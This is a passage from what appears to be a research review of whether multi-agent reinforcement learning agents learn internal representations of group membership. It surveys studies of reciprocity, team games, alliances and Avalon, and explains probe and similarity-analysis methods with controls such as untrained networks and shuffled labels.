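In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), 50 simple learners, 45 in one group and 5 in the other, play a donation game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. The donor sees directly whether the recipient belongs to its own group and whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad, so its whole policy is a table with four cases. An observer then updates the donor's reputation using a fixed rule, or norm, that may differ for interactions within and between groups.

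Smit and Santos first calculated which of the 65,536 possible combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group were stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy would earn more. In 18 of the stable combinations, both groups cooperated at least some of the time and ignored the group label. In 10, both groups used it. No stable combination paired a group that used the label with one that ignored it. In stable combinations where the majority always refused to give, the minority did too.

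Even with a benefit ten times the cost, some norms that could sustain fair cooperation in theory failed to lead the learners to it. The learners did well under Stern Judging, a norm under which it is good to help those in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, and bad to do the reverse. When the benefit was smaller, success depended on how many agents started out ignoring groups and helping only those with good reputations.

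Agents can thus learn to disregard a label they can always see, provided that a better cue is equally easy to observe. Reputation serves the same purpose here as the crown, since it is public and almost always accurate. The experiment cannot show that agents would build up such reputations themselves, or that they represent groups, because the environment provides information about who belongs to their own group.

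Group bias can appear even when nobody uses a label to decide whom to help. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) analyses a mathematical model of the donation game in which opinions about individuals may circulate only within each group. Members of a group then agree about who is good, but the two groups often disagree. Under Stern Judging, a donor's reputation suffers if they help someone the observer considers bad, so these disagreements reduce cooperation between groups. On a grid, teammates who stay together and see the same events might similarly come to favour one another.

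The same model includes a version of the storage argument: agents pay a fee to look up an individual's reputation, but can form a stereotype for free by judging one random member of a group and applying the verdict to the whole group. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that stereotyping could spread and persist even where it lowered cooperation for everyone, but that it died out under Stern Judging when all information was public.

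The four cases in Smit and Santos's table also make a good test for more complex agents. The experimenter lets a frozen agent watch ingroup and outgroup figures behave well or badly, then offers it choices among the four kinds of figure. The most informative choice is between an ingroup figure with a bad record and an outgroup figure with a good one, because an agent that goes by the label will choose the first and one that knows individuals will choose the second. Repeating the choice after one, three and ten observations would show how many observations it takes to outweigh the label.

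### How much memory, and how many others

Recurrent networks can learn about a partner under the right conditions. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each of two subtasks, and the agent decided which subtask its partner worked on. When paired with unfamiliar partners, agents with memory that had trained with many partners did better than agents that lacked memory or had trained with only one partner.

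These agents' memories also contained information about how fast the partner was. They contained much less of it when the agent could not direct its partner, less than even the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner. Meeting many kinds of partner is evidently not enough if none of the agent's decisions depend on how they differ. But each agent in Overcooked faced one partner at a time and never had to link what it learned to a badge. In the boat race, agents had to do this for five others at once, which may be why memory helped so much less there.

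The experimenter should therefore vary the number of partners. With two or three, an agent can easily keep a separate record of each, so the experiment is unlikely to find a group variable. With very many, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, and a visible label becomes the only thing it can use. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, Stewart and Raihani (2023) model human stereotyping by assuming that people treat those in their own social circle as individuals and everyone else by group. An agent might also do both, keeping records of the partners it meets often and sorting the rest by group. A sensible range for a first experiment would be 4, 8 and 16 partners per episode.

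Individuals should also be as easy to tell apart as groups. In the boat race, colour covered the whole figure, while the badge identifying each individual covered only four pixels. A darker identifying pixel had already hampered agents in a study by Köster and colleagues. If the badge is hard to see, agents may sort by colour only because colour is easier to detect.

An agent that chooses well may have only memorised individuals. The test proposed earlier, in which it chooses between two strangers in unfamiliar colours, would show whether it has learned anything that applies beyond the individuals it knows.

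## What agents trained in team conflict and shifting alliances show

The agents in the last two sections had good and bad partners but no enemies. Other researchers have trained agents to fight, either in fixed teams or in games where players find their own allies. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022, and none of it was designed to compare conflict with cooperation. How useful it is for that comparison depends on whether the agents could see who was on their side, whether anyone examined their networks, and whether researchers also trained similar agents in a cooperative version of the same game.

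### Teams the agent can see

In capture the flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play it in a three-dimensional video game, with two players on each side (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Players can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base. For every match, the program chose a map, picked teammates and opponents from the 30 agents, and put them on the red or the blue team at random.

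The agents did not have to work out who was on which side. The screen showed each agent its own team, and *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), which announced the work's publication in *Science*, includes a picture of red and blue players. An agent could presumably recognise a teammate by comparing colours. It had to compare them again in each match, because red players were allies in some matches and opponents in others.

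To find out what information the agents' networks encoded, the researchers took 40 yes-or-no facts about the game, each at five times from shortly before the present moment to shortly after it. The resulting 200 features included whether the agent had recently seen its teammate and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base. For each feature, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a moment with the feature above one without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were away from their bases scored 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a baseline agent that had trained only against copies of itself. Probes could read facts about the flags earlier in the agents' training than facts about the teammate's situation.

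The activity of some single units in the network also matched facts about other players. Jaderberg and colleagues found one that was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. They counted a unit as selective if a threshold on its value classified more than 97 per cent of 450,000 moments correctly. This test can be easy to pass, since a rule that always answered "no" would pass if the teammate held the flag less than 3 per cent of the time.

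A unit for "my teammate has the flag" may not be part of a group representation, because the network could detect this from the flag status shown on screen, without recognising anyone as a teammate. Players cannot carry their own team's flag, since touching it after it has been dropped returns it to base. If someone other than the agent is carrying the enemy flag, it must therefore be a teammate. DeepMind's summary of the research describes another unit that is active when the agent's own flag is taken, which only an opponent can do.

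The agents probably used more than the on-screen display to tell when an opponent had a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which parts of the picture most affected a unit in the network that responded to this situation. At first it was the opponent carrying the flag, then both opponents, and finally, once the flag was back at base, the on-screen display. This suggests that the network linked the flag to the players, but it may have classed them as opponents by colour alone. The researchers did not test whether altering any of these units during play changed the agents' behaviour.

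The researchers also trained some agents on a cooperative version called fetch, which is the same game without opponents. Pairs of these agents captured an average of 44 flags per match of fetch, compared with 37 for pairs trained on the full game. Among the studies in this section, this is the closest to a matched cooperative condition, but the researchers report no probes of the fetch-trained agents. Probes would not have isolated the effect of conflict anyway, because the only other player in fetch is an ally, so knowing who belongs to which team does not help.

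### Allies the agent has to work out

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that had a stake in one another's rewards but could not be sure how large it was. At the start of each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups. It gives each agent i a set of weights Tᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 and are zero for everyone outside its group. The agent then receives

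r′ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is the reward that agent j earned in the original game.

Suppose A and B form a group, C is alone, and A's weights are 0.6 for itself, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two of the three agents play at a time and the third gets nothing. The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other loses 2.

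| What happens | Original rewards of A, B and C | What A receives |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cooperate | 2, 2, 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, −2, 0 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 |
| A and C cooperate | 2, 0, 2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| A defects, C cooperates | 4, 0, −2 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

In a single meeting, A does better to cooperate with B and defect against C, even if the other player defects.

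B may not cooperate in return. If its weights are 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for A, it gets 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 by defecting against a cooperative A, but only 2 by cooperating. The welfare trade-off ratio that Qi and colleagues describe is an agent's weight for another divided by its weight for itself, here 0.67 for A towards B and 0.43 for B towards A. Baker's agents can therefore have positive ratios during training, unlike agents that receive only their own reward.

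Each agent sees all the weights with random noise added, and also sees how noisy each reading is. The amount of noise differs between agents, so A may know almost exactly how much reward it shares with B while B's reading of the same relationship is nearly useless. B then has to judge from what A does. In the tests, Baker removes both the sharing and the noise, so every agent receives only its own reward and knows it.

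Agents trained only on their own reward learned always to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained with uncertain stakes cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Baker averaged these results over ten training runs. When the agents with uncertain stakes all saw the same noisy readings, they also ended up always defecting, so cooperation required differences in what the agents knew.

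Baker also tested whether agents learn from games they only watch. A trained agent watched two others play and joined only in the last round, when it met one of them for the first time. It defected more often against a player that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained without noise learned to do this. Each player was identified by 16 random numbers that changed each episode, so the agent had to connect a new identity with the behavior it had just seen. The training algorithm covered stretches of 20 steps, the average length of a game, which avoids the gap between evidence and choice that may have hampered the boat-race agents.

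In a harder test, the agent first played a few rounds itself with another trained agent, then watched that agent play against one that always defected, and finally played both. In some runs it cooperated up to 60 per cent more with its earlier partner. This happened only when the training had included noise and many games against older versions of the agents.

These results show that the agents remembered how others had behaved, but they could have done so by tracking individuals without representing groups. A player that always defects treats everyone badly, so an agent can predict its behavior without knowing whose side it is on. A test for groups would need a player that treats some players better than others. For example, the agent could cooperate with B for a while and then watch a stranger cooperate with C but defect against B. An agent that represents sides should expect the stranger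 to defect against it too, even though the stranger cooperated with C.

### Finding allies during play

Conflict gives agents a reason to form alliances, but ordinary training often fails to produce them. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) attribute this failure to an "alliance dilemma", in which two players could gain by working together against a third, but each has a reason not to rely on the other.

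Their Matching game is a simple case. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. If all three agree, each gets a third. If the third player always chooses 0, the other two face the following payoffs, with the player's own payoff first.

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
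| Player chooses 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Player chooses 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Both players do best if they choose 1 together, but a player who chooses 1 alone gets nothing, while choosing 0 guarantees at least a third. Agents that gradually adjusted their choices toward higher reward both settled on 0 unless they started in the alliance. Hughes and colleagues found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

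The same thing happened in a longer game called Gifting, which the researchers also present as a toy model of economic competition. Three players start with five chips each and take turns giving a chip to another player or discarding one. The player with the most chips at the end gets 1 point, and players who tie for first place share it. Agents with ordinary training learned to discard all their chips and got a third of a point each. Two of them could have got half a point each by exchanging chips, leaving the third with nothing. When the researchers replaced one of the agents with a program that copied another agent's gifts, the agent it copied learned to give.

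Alliances also formed when agents could sign contracts that the game enforced. With three agents, each competed to be one of the two that reached a deal. Each agent's observation included the contract offers from the previous step, so the agents could see who had made a deal with whom. The experiments examined only behaviour, but they are another reason to fix the groups by rule.

Baker's agents formed alliances without contracts. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents repeatedly chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If the choice is one-sided, the agent that chose loses 2 points and the chosen agent gains 1. An agent can therefore profit by deserting its partner, because it gets 2 points with the new partner and 1 more if the old one still chooses it. Selfish agents formed no pairs. Agents trained with uncertain stakes formed pairs that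 often lasted for most of the episode, even though the tests assigned no teams.

But an agent doesn't need to represent groups to form such a pair. It can see who chose whom in the previous round, so a rule such as "choose whoever chose you last time" would keep a pair together once it had formed. Pairs are also too small to show whether an agent treats group members as interchangeable.

Oasis, Baker's most complex environment, comes closer to a fight between sides. Three agents move around a simulated physical world with only enough food for two, and they can attack each other. They earn a point for every step they stay alive. When they die, they lose 100 points and wait at the edge of the area for 100 steps. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. When agents were trained with uncertain stakes, up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, and the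 agents died less often overall. Baker infers that two agents had formed a coalition and were keeping the third away from the food. The rule that sends dead agents to the edge cannot alone explain the difference, because it applied to the selfish agents too.

Deaths are an indirect measure of alliance, because two agents might leave each other alone while each fights off the third. A record of who attacked whom, and in what order, would show whether they also joined each other's attacks and defended each other, as Pietraszewski's definition requires. Baker's agents also did worse in Oasis than agents with fixed teams of two against one, so their alliances were imperfect.

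### Teams that nobody can see

In the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*, five players are split into two fixed teams, three loyal members of the Resistance and two spies, with no visible sign of who is on which team. The spies know each other. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are but has to keep that knowledge secret. The other two loyal players have to identify the spies from how people vote and which missions fail.

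Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built a program called DeepRole for this game. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways of assigning the roles. There are ten possible pairs of spies, three players who could then be Merlin, and two spies who could have the special role of guessing Merlin's identity at the end. As play goes on, DeepRole updates the probabilities:

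P(roles | play) ∝ P(roles) × possible(roles, play) × Πᵢ P(actions of player i | roles)

The middle term is 0 if what happened rules out that assignment and 1 otherwise.

Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. Only a spy can make a mission fail, so at least one of them is a spy, which rules out the three possible pairs of spies that include neither player. For an outside observer, the chance that player 1 is a spy rises from 4 in 10 to 4 in 7, and the chance that player 3 is a spy falls from 4 in 10 to 2 in 7. DeepRole then adjusts these probabilities based on how likely each player would be to act as it did in each role.

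The probabilities feed into neural networks that estimate which side will win, and these estimates guide DeepRole's choices. DeepRole won more often than the other programs that Serrino and colleagues tested. After training only against itself, it also did better than human players, both as a teammate and as an opponent.

DeepRole thus has an internal variable for who is on whose team, which it infers from the players' actions and uses to choose its own. But Serrino and colleagues designed this variable into the algorithm, so their results do not show that training alone would produce one. An experimenter could still use DeepRole for comparison, by training a general-purpose network on Avalon and checking whether the network's internal state contains something like DeepRole's probabilities.

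*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) reports exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players, the largest of which has 26 million possible endings. An experimenter could use these solutions to measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible play. If it falls far short, a missing group variable might only mean that the agent never learned the game.

### Adding a hostile group

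Only one of these studies compares the same kind of agent with and without an enemy group. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, placed agents on a map either in a single group or in two groups that start out hostile to each other. The agents follow hand-written plans instead of learning by reinforcement. They choose among plans such as finding food, healing others, exchanging information or attacking to satisfy built-in needs for food, freedom from pain, affiliation, certainty and competence.

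Each agent keeps a social score between −1 and 1 for every agent it has met. The programmers set the starting scores at about 0.75 for members of the agent's own group and about −0.9 for members of the other group, or −0.5 in a milder version. Friendly acts then raise a score by 0.1 and attacks lower it by 0.1. Agents can also pass on their opinions of others. Scores fade towards zero over time.

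The programmers also made outsiders more attractive to attack. A successful attack changes the attacker's affiliation by −0.25 × (s + 1) and its certainty by −0.35 × s³, where s is the attacker's score for its victim. Attacking a member of its own group at s = 0.75 lowers the agent's affiliation by 0.44 and its certainty by 0.15. Attacking an outsider at s = −0.9 lowers its affiliation by only 0.025 and raises its certainty by 0.26. The hostility between groups follows quite directly from these settings.

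Strong ties at the end of a run must come largely from what the agents did during it, because the starting scores fade. If two agents have no further contact after their first meeting, fading alone brings a score of 0.75 down to 0.06 over 5,000 steps and a score of −0.9 up to −0.02. The starting scores did, however, influence whom the agents approached and whom they attacked.

Volkmer and Alsabah ran each version nine times. Agents in a single group fought one another at first and then mostly settled into pairs of close friends. When there were two groups, agents shifted their attacks towards the other group and formed more strong friendships within their own. Friendships between the groups also formed in four of the nine runs with the more hostile starting scores, typically when an agent short of affiliation met an outsider and no one else was nearby.

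The greater cohesion may come from more contact within the group rather than from conflict. Volkmer and Alsabah explain that agents with a rival group nearby had to move more to find food and avoid enemies, which broke up the pairs and led them to meet more of their own group. Adding a second group also put more agents on the map. A second group with friendly or neutral starting scores would have shown how much of the change was due to hostility.

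The simulation also can't show that agents develop a group representation. Group membership sets the score at the first meeting, and after that each agent stores only opinions of individuals, much like the agents of Gray and colleagues.

### The gap between behaviour and representation

| Study | Can agents see who is on whose side? | What the researchers measured | Cooperative condition |
|---|---|---|---|
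| Jaderberg and colleagues | Yes | Behaviour and internal state | Fetch, without probes |
| Baker | Only through noise in training; the tests assign no sides | Behaviour | None |
| Hughes and colleagues | No sides at the start; contract offers are visible | Behaviour | None |
| Serrino and colleagues | No, apart from the spies and Merlin | Success in play; the belief is built in | None |
| Volkmer and Alsabah | Yes, when they first meet | Behaviour and social scores | A single group, which also fights internally |

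Agents in conflict can learn to work with allies, respond to reputations and exclude a rival. But the only researchers who looked inside a network for what it had learned used a game that showed agents which team they were on. In the studies where agents had to work out whom to rely on, researchers recorded only the agents' behavior, so these studies don't show whether a network that has inferred its allies represents them as a group.

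Examining such networks should be practical. In 2025, Mon-Williams and colleagues found information about a partner's abilities in the memories of their Overcooked agents, though those agents only cooperated. Baker's agents have a similar recurrent memory. His method could also provide a better comparison than fetch. In the experiments described so far, the reward weights were never negative, so an agent might be indifferent to outsiders but never gained directly from their losses. An experimenter could train one population this way and another with negative weights for outsiders, keeping the game, the groups and the noise the same.

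Baker tried negative weights after his main experiments and mentions that agents then learned to track reputations much more reliably. He gives no figures, so this is only a hint that conflict helps. Negative weights also make it more harmful to mistake an enemy for a friend, so the experimenter would again have to make group information equally valuable across conditions before attributing any difference to conflict.

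## Reading group membership from an agent's internal state

To look for a group variable, the experimenter needs a trained agent that has stopped learning, many encounters between it and other figures, and a record of its network's activity during each one. A probe can then show whether that activity differs between encounters with ingroup and outgroup members. Jaderberg and colleagues used probes on their capture-the-flag agents. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the network's states with one another. Either method can give a positive result for a network that has learned nothing about groups, so most of the effort goes into designing controls.

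### Recording encounters and training the probe

The experimenter freezes the network's weights, lets the agent watch some figures interact, and then has it meet them one at a time. Ingroup and outgroup figures should appear at the same distances and angles, because the network will encode position. In each encounter, the experimenter saves the values of the network's units as a list of numbers, h, and labels it 1 for an ingroup member and 0 for an outgroup member. For an agent with 256 memory units, like the agents of Köster and colleagues, h has 256 entries.

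A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(ingroup | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the agent's network alone. With just three units, for example, h = (0.2, 0.9, −0.4), w = (1, 2, 0.5) and b = −1 give a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. If there are more than two groups, the probe has a separate list of weights wₖ for each group and picks the one with the largest wₖ · h.

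Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes of this kind on an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their smallest probes had only 160 weights, which made them unlikely to fit accidental patterns. The experimenter should also penalise large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains why, without this penalty, probes can predict a property very well from patterns of activity that the network does not use.

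The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on which encounters are held out for testing. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded their soup-making agents with 46 partners, 20 times each in every kitchen, then trained probes on 16 of each set of 20 recordings and tested them on the other four. Every partner in the test had also appeared in training, so the result does not show that the probes would work for new partners. A study of groups should hold out whole individuals and whole sets of colours. For instance, it could train the probe on encounters with red and blue figures and test it on unfamiliar green and yellow ones whose allegiances the agent has just observed.

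Brain researchers use the same kind of test to rule out visual cues. In *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, participants judged personality descriptions with reference to the person named by a cue word. A classifier trained to distinguish brain activity for "Present Self" from activity for "Past Self" could also distinguish "Mother" from "Queen". The two pairs of cues look very different, so the classifier had probably picked up social distance. *fMRI Repetition Suppression During Generalized Social Categorization* applies a similar idea to groups. Its researchers assigned people to arbitrary teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and looked for brain regions that would respond to a teammate and a member of the same political party as instances of one category.

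Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is more common. In the 6:2 condition of Köster and colleagues, about 79 per cent of an agent's fellow players shared its colour, so a probe that always output "ingroup" would be right about that often. Averaging the accuracy for ingroup members with the accuracy for outgroup members avoids this, because such a probe would then score 50 per cent. Bush and colleagues had a similar imbalance and used a score that weights every class equally.

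### Which layers and moments to read

The layers closest to the input process only the current picture, so they can reveal little more than a figure's appearance and current action. If an agent has to infer membership from past conduct, the recurrent memory and the layers after it are better places to look. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of their agent's three recurrent layers and found little difference between them. Information about group membership might be spread less evenly, for example if the memory stores who helped whom and a later layer computes the groups from that record.

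Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained separate probes for different times in an episode. At the start, the probes predicted a partner's speed no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. Comparing probes across time would also be a useful check in a study of groups. If the colours change meaning in every episode, they don't indicate at the first step who is on the agent's side. A probe that succeeds at that point must be using something else, such as a difference in where the two teams start.

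Probing is also especially informative at two later moments. The first is just after a figure has left the agent's field of view, when the network can no longer see it. The second is just before the agent chooses whether to approach, because once the agent has turned towards the figure, its memory will reflect the turn, and the probe may detect the agent's choice instead of the figure's membership.

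A further test would be to have a figure change sides during an episode. Mon-Williams and colleagues did something similar with abilities, replacing the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent's average internal state then came to resemble its state in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. These agents had met such replacements in training, and agents in a study of groups would also need some experience of figures that change sides.

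### Why high accuracy can mean nothing

If colour always matches group, a probe that identifies membership with 98 per cent accuracy in a trained agent could do equally well on an untrained network, because red and blue figures already differ in the observation and random weights rarely erase that difference.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain this mathematically. A network with enough random units combines its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can recover almost any property that varies smoothly with those inputs. In their simulation, a probe could recover a position given by two numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 random units.

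Information decoded from a trained network may not result from learning, even when the network was rewarded for the property in question. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a network that builds molecules step by step and was rewarded for making them resemble drugs. Linear probes could read drug-likeness and other chemical properties from its internal values. But the same probes did essentially as well on every property when applied to an untrained network of identical design, and the scores for drug-likeness differed by no more than 0.005. The network's design and the way it received the molecules had made the properties readable. Similarly, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) found that an untrained convolutional network provides a strong baseline for reading the state of a video game from its images.

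### Controls for the probe

The most important control is therefore an untrained network with the same architecture, given the observations recorded from the trained agent. If the untrained network controlled a figure itself, the figure would move at random and the network would receive different observations, which would make the comparison unfair. Several sets of random weights are better than one, since some will happen to preserve more information than others.

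A probe can also work directly on the input. Bush and colleagues gave their baseline probes the raw picture of the Sokoban puzzle, and the probes that read the agent's internal state did far better. The current picture is a reasonable baseline in Sokoban because the agent sees the whole board. On a grid with a limited view, the baseline probe also needs the earlier pictures, because the agent may remember them. A sufficiently powerful probe could extract from that history any information the network holds, since the network has no other source. Comparing linear probes shows only whether the network has put membership into a more readable form.

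Shuffled labels show how much a probe can learn by itself. If the experimenter assigns a random label to every encounter, a sound probe should score at chance on new encounters. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding version. They probed a language model for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control.

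| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. For trained agents, the experimenter would assign each individual a random group that stays fixed across encounters. The probe's accuracy on these random groups shows how well it can do by recognising individuals. When the test contains only new individuals, memorisation cannot help, so accuracy on the random groups falls to chance.

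Hewitt and Liang also found that the first layer of their language model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words were easier to recognise in the first layer. In a comparison of agents trained in cooperation and in conflict, probes could likewise appear to find more group information in whichever population's networks distinguish individuals better.

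However, selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the random-tag control on an untrained language model, and control accuracy dropped substantially. It is therefore better to report both the task and control accuracies than only their difference.

When colour predicts membership imperfectly, researchers should shuffle the labels only among figures of the same colour. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control. Its probes predicted whether a language model would succeed from a given state, and success rates varied by position in the text. The researchers shuffled the labels within each position to keep its success rate the same, and the real probes still did better than the control probes. In a grid world where colour indicates the right group 80 per cent of the time,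 shuffling within colours preserves that rate. A control probe could then score 80 per cent from colour alone, so a real probe would have to score higher to show that the agent's state contains more information about membership than colour provides.

Swapping colours between episodes makes reliance on colour even easier to detect. The experimenter trains the probe on episodes in which red figures are the agent's allies and tests it on episodes in which blue figures are. A probe that relies on colour will then be wrong almost every time, while one that relies on membership will still be right. Accuracy near 50 per cent would mean that neither signal transfers to the test episodes.

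### Separating ingroup status from colour

If each team has its own colour and the experimenter records only red agents, "ingroup" and "red" always coincide, so the experimenter needs to record blue agents too. But separately trained networks use their units differently, so a probe trained on a red agent's network cannot simply be applied to a blue agent's. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using a network that has played on both teams in training and recording it in both roles.

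| Agent's colour | Other's colour | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Ingroup |
| Red | Blue | Outgroup |
| Blue | Red | Outgroup |
| Blue | Blue | Ingroup |

A linear probe given only the two colours as separate inputs can get at most three of the four rows right, because the meaning of the other's colour reverses when the agent's own colour changes. If a linear probe on the network's internal state gets all four right, the network must have combined the two colours.

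That combination may not result from training, because random units also combine their inputs. This is how the random networks in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues made position so easy to read. The untrained control is therefore still necessary. Even a clear advantage for the trained network might mean only that it has learned to compare colours. Tests with a grey agent and figures in new colours, like those described earlier, would rule this out.

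### Reading an opponent's identity

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared trained and untrained networks in this way, but looked for an opponent's identity instead of its group. Their agent condenses its observations into short lists of numbers, called embeddings, that help it predict future events. One embedding predicts the agent's own future reward. Another combines the first with embeddings that predict the opponent's actions, what the opponent sees, and the future state of the game.

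The researchers froze the embeddings and trained a small linear classifier to identify which opponent the agent was facing. They used 1,600 episodes for training and another 400 for testing. As a control, they applied the same kind of classifier to a randomly initialised encoder with the same architecture as the one that predicts reward. They did this in a simple form of poker, a chase where the agent is the prey, and a game where two agents collect food and sometimes need each other's help.

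In all three games, both learned embeddings identified the opponent well above chance and consistently better than the untrained encoder. The paper plots the accuracies over the course of an episode but does not give exact figures. The poker result is the clearest, because the untrained encoder stayed near chance there. The poker opponents followed six fixed strategies, so guessing would be right about one time in six if each appeared equally often. All six looked the same to the agent, which had to recognise them by when they bet.

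This is good evidence that a network can learn to distinguish opponents by their conduct, but weaker evidence that it can learn to do so from reward, because the encoders learned from separate prediction tasks and reward trained only the part that combined their outputs. The agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues learned from reward alone, but the researchers compared the agents' memories with random numbers, which contain no information about what the agents observed. An untrained network would have been a harder baseline. A study of groups should combine the strengths of both studies by training agents on reward and using an untrained network as a control.

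A test for group representations would also need to label opponents by team. With twelve opponents in two teams of six, for example, the experimenter could train a classifier to identify the team using four members of each, then test it on the other two. If the network had stored only twelve separate identities, the classifier would have little information for identifying the teams of the opponents it hadn't seen.

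### Comparing distances between internal states

A probe tests for one pattern that separates the groups, whereas representational similarity analysis uses the whole internal state to show which individuals the network represents similarly. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method to neuroscience in 2008, and Leibo and colleagues suggested using it for the "virtual neuroscience" of trained agents.

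The experimenter averages the network's state over many encounters with each individual, measures the distance between each pair of averages, and compares these distances with those a hypothesis predicts. Each average should cover the same number of encounters, because smaller samples are noisier and noise increases the distances.

Suppose an agent has met four others. Individuals 1 and 2 form one group, and 3 and 4 the other. Individuals 1 and 3 are red, while 2 and 4 are blue. Individuals 1 and 4 collect one kind of resource, and 2 and 3 the other. Group, colour and resource therefore each divide the four differently. Under each hypothesis, the predicted distance is 0 between individuals in the same category and 1 between the rest. The measured distances are invented.

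| Pair | Measured distance | Group prediction | Colour prediction | Resource prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with measured distance | | 0.97 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

The correlation between measured distances d and predicted distances m is

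r = Σ(d − d̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

where the bars denote averages over the six pairs. For the group prediction this is 0.733 / √(0.428 × 1.333), or about 0.97. For colour, the top of the fraction is −0.367, which gives about −0.49.

The negative correlation for colour is not separate evidence that the network ignores colour. Every pair has a distance of 0 under exactly one of the three predictions, so the three correlations must add up to zero. If one is 0.97, the other two must average about −0.49.

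The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four individuals are too few to rule out chance. To test for chance, the experimenter reassigns the individuals to groups in every possible way and counts how often the correlation is at least as high. Four individuals can be split into two pairs in only three ways, including the true one, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. Eight individuals can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, which allows a p-value as low as 1/35, or about 0.03. Shuffling the six pairwise distances would give more arrangements but would be wrong, because the distances are not independent. If individual 1 is close to individual 2, and 2 is close to 3, then 1 cannot be far from 3.

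A network can encode group membership and still show a low correlation, because the analysis covers everything the network encodes. If most of the activity concerns food and walls, a few units that track membership will hardly affect the distances. In three 1,024-unit networks compared by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe could recover position almost perfectly, yet position accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in activity in one network, 78 per cent in another, and only about 20 per cent in the third, which was untrained. Experimenters should therefore use probes and distances together, and also run both on an untrained network.

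### Turning theories of groups into predicted distances

An experimenter can derive a table of predicted distances, called a distance matrix, from each of the rival theories of groups and from the simpler explanations they want to rule out.

| Hypothesis | Predicted distance between individuals i and j |
|---|---|
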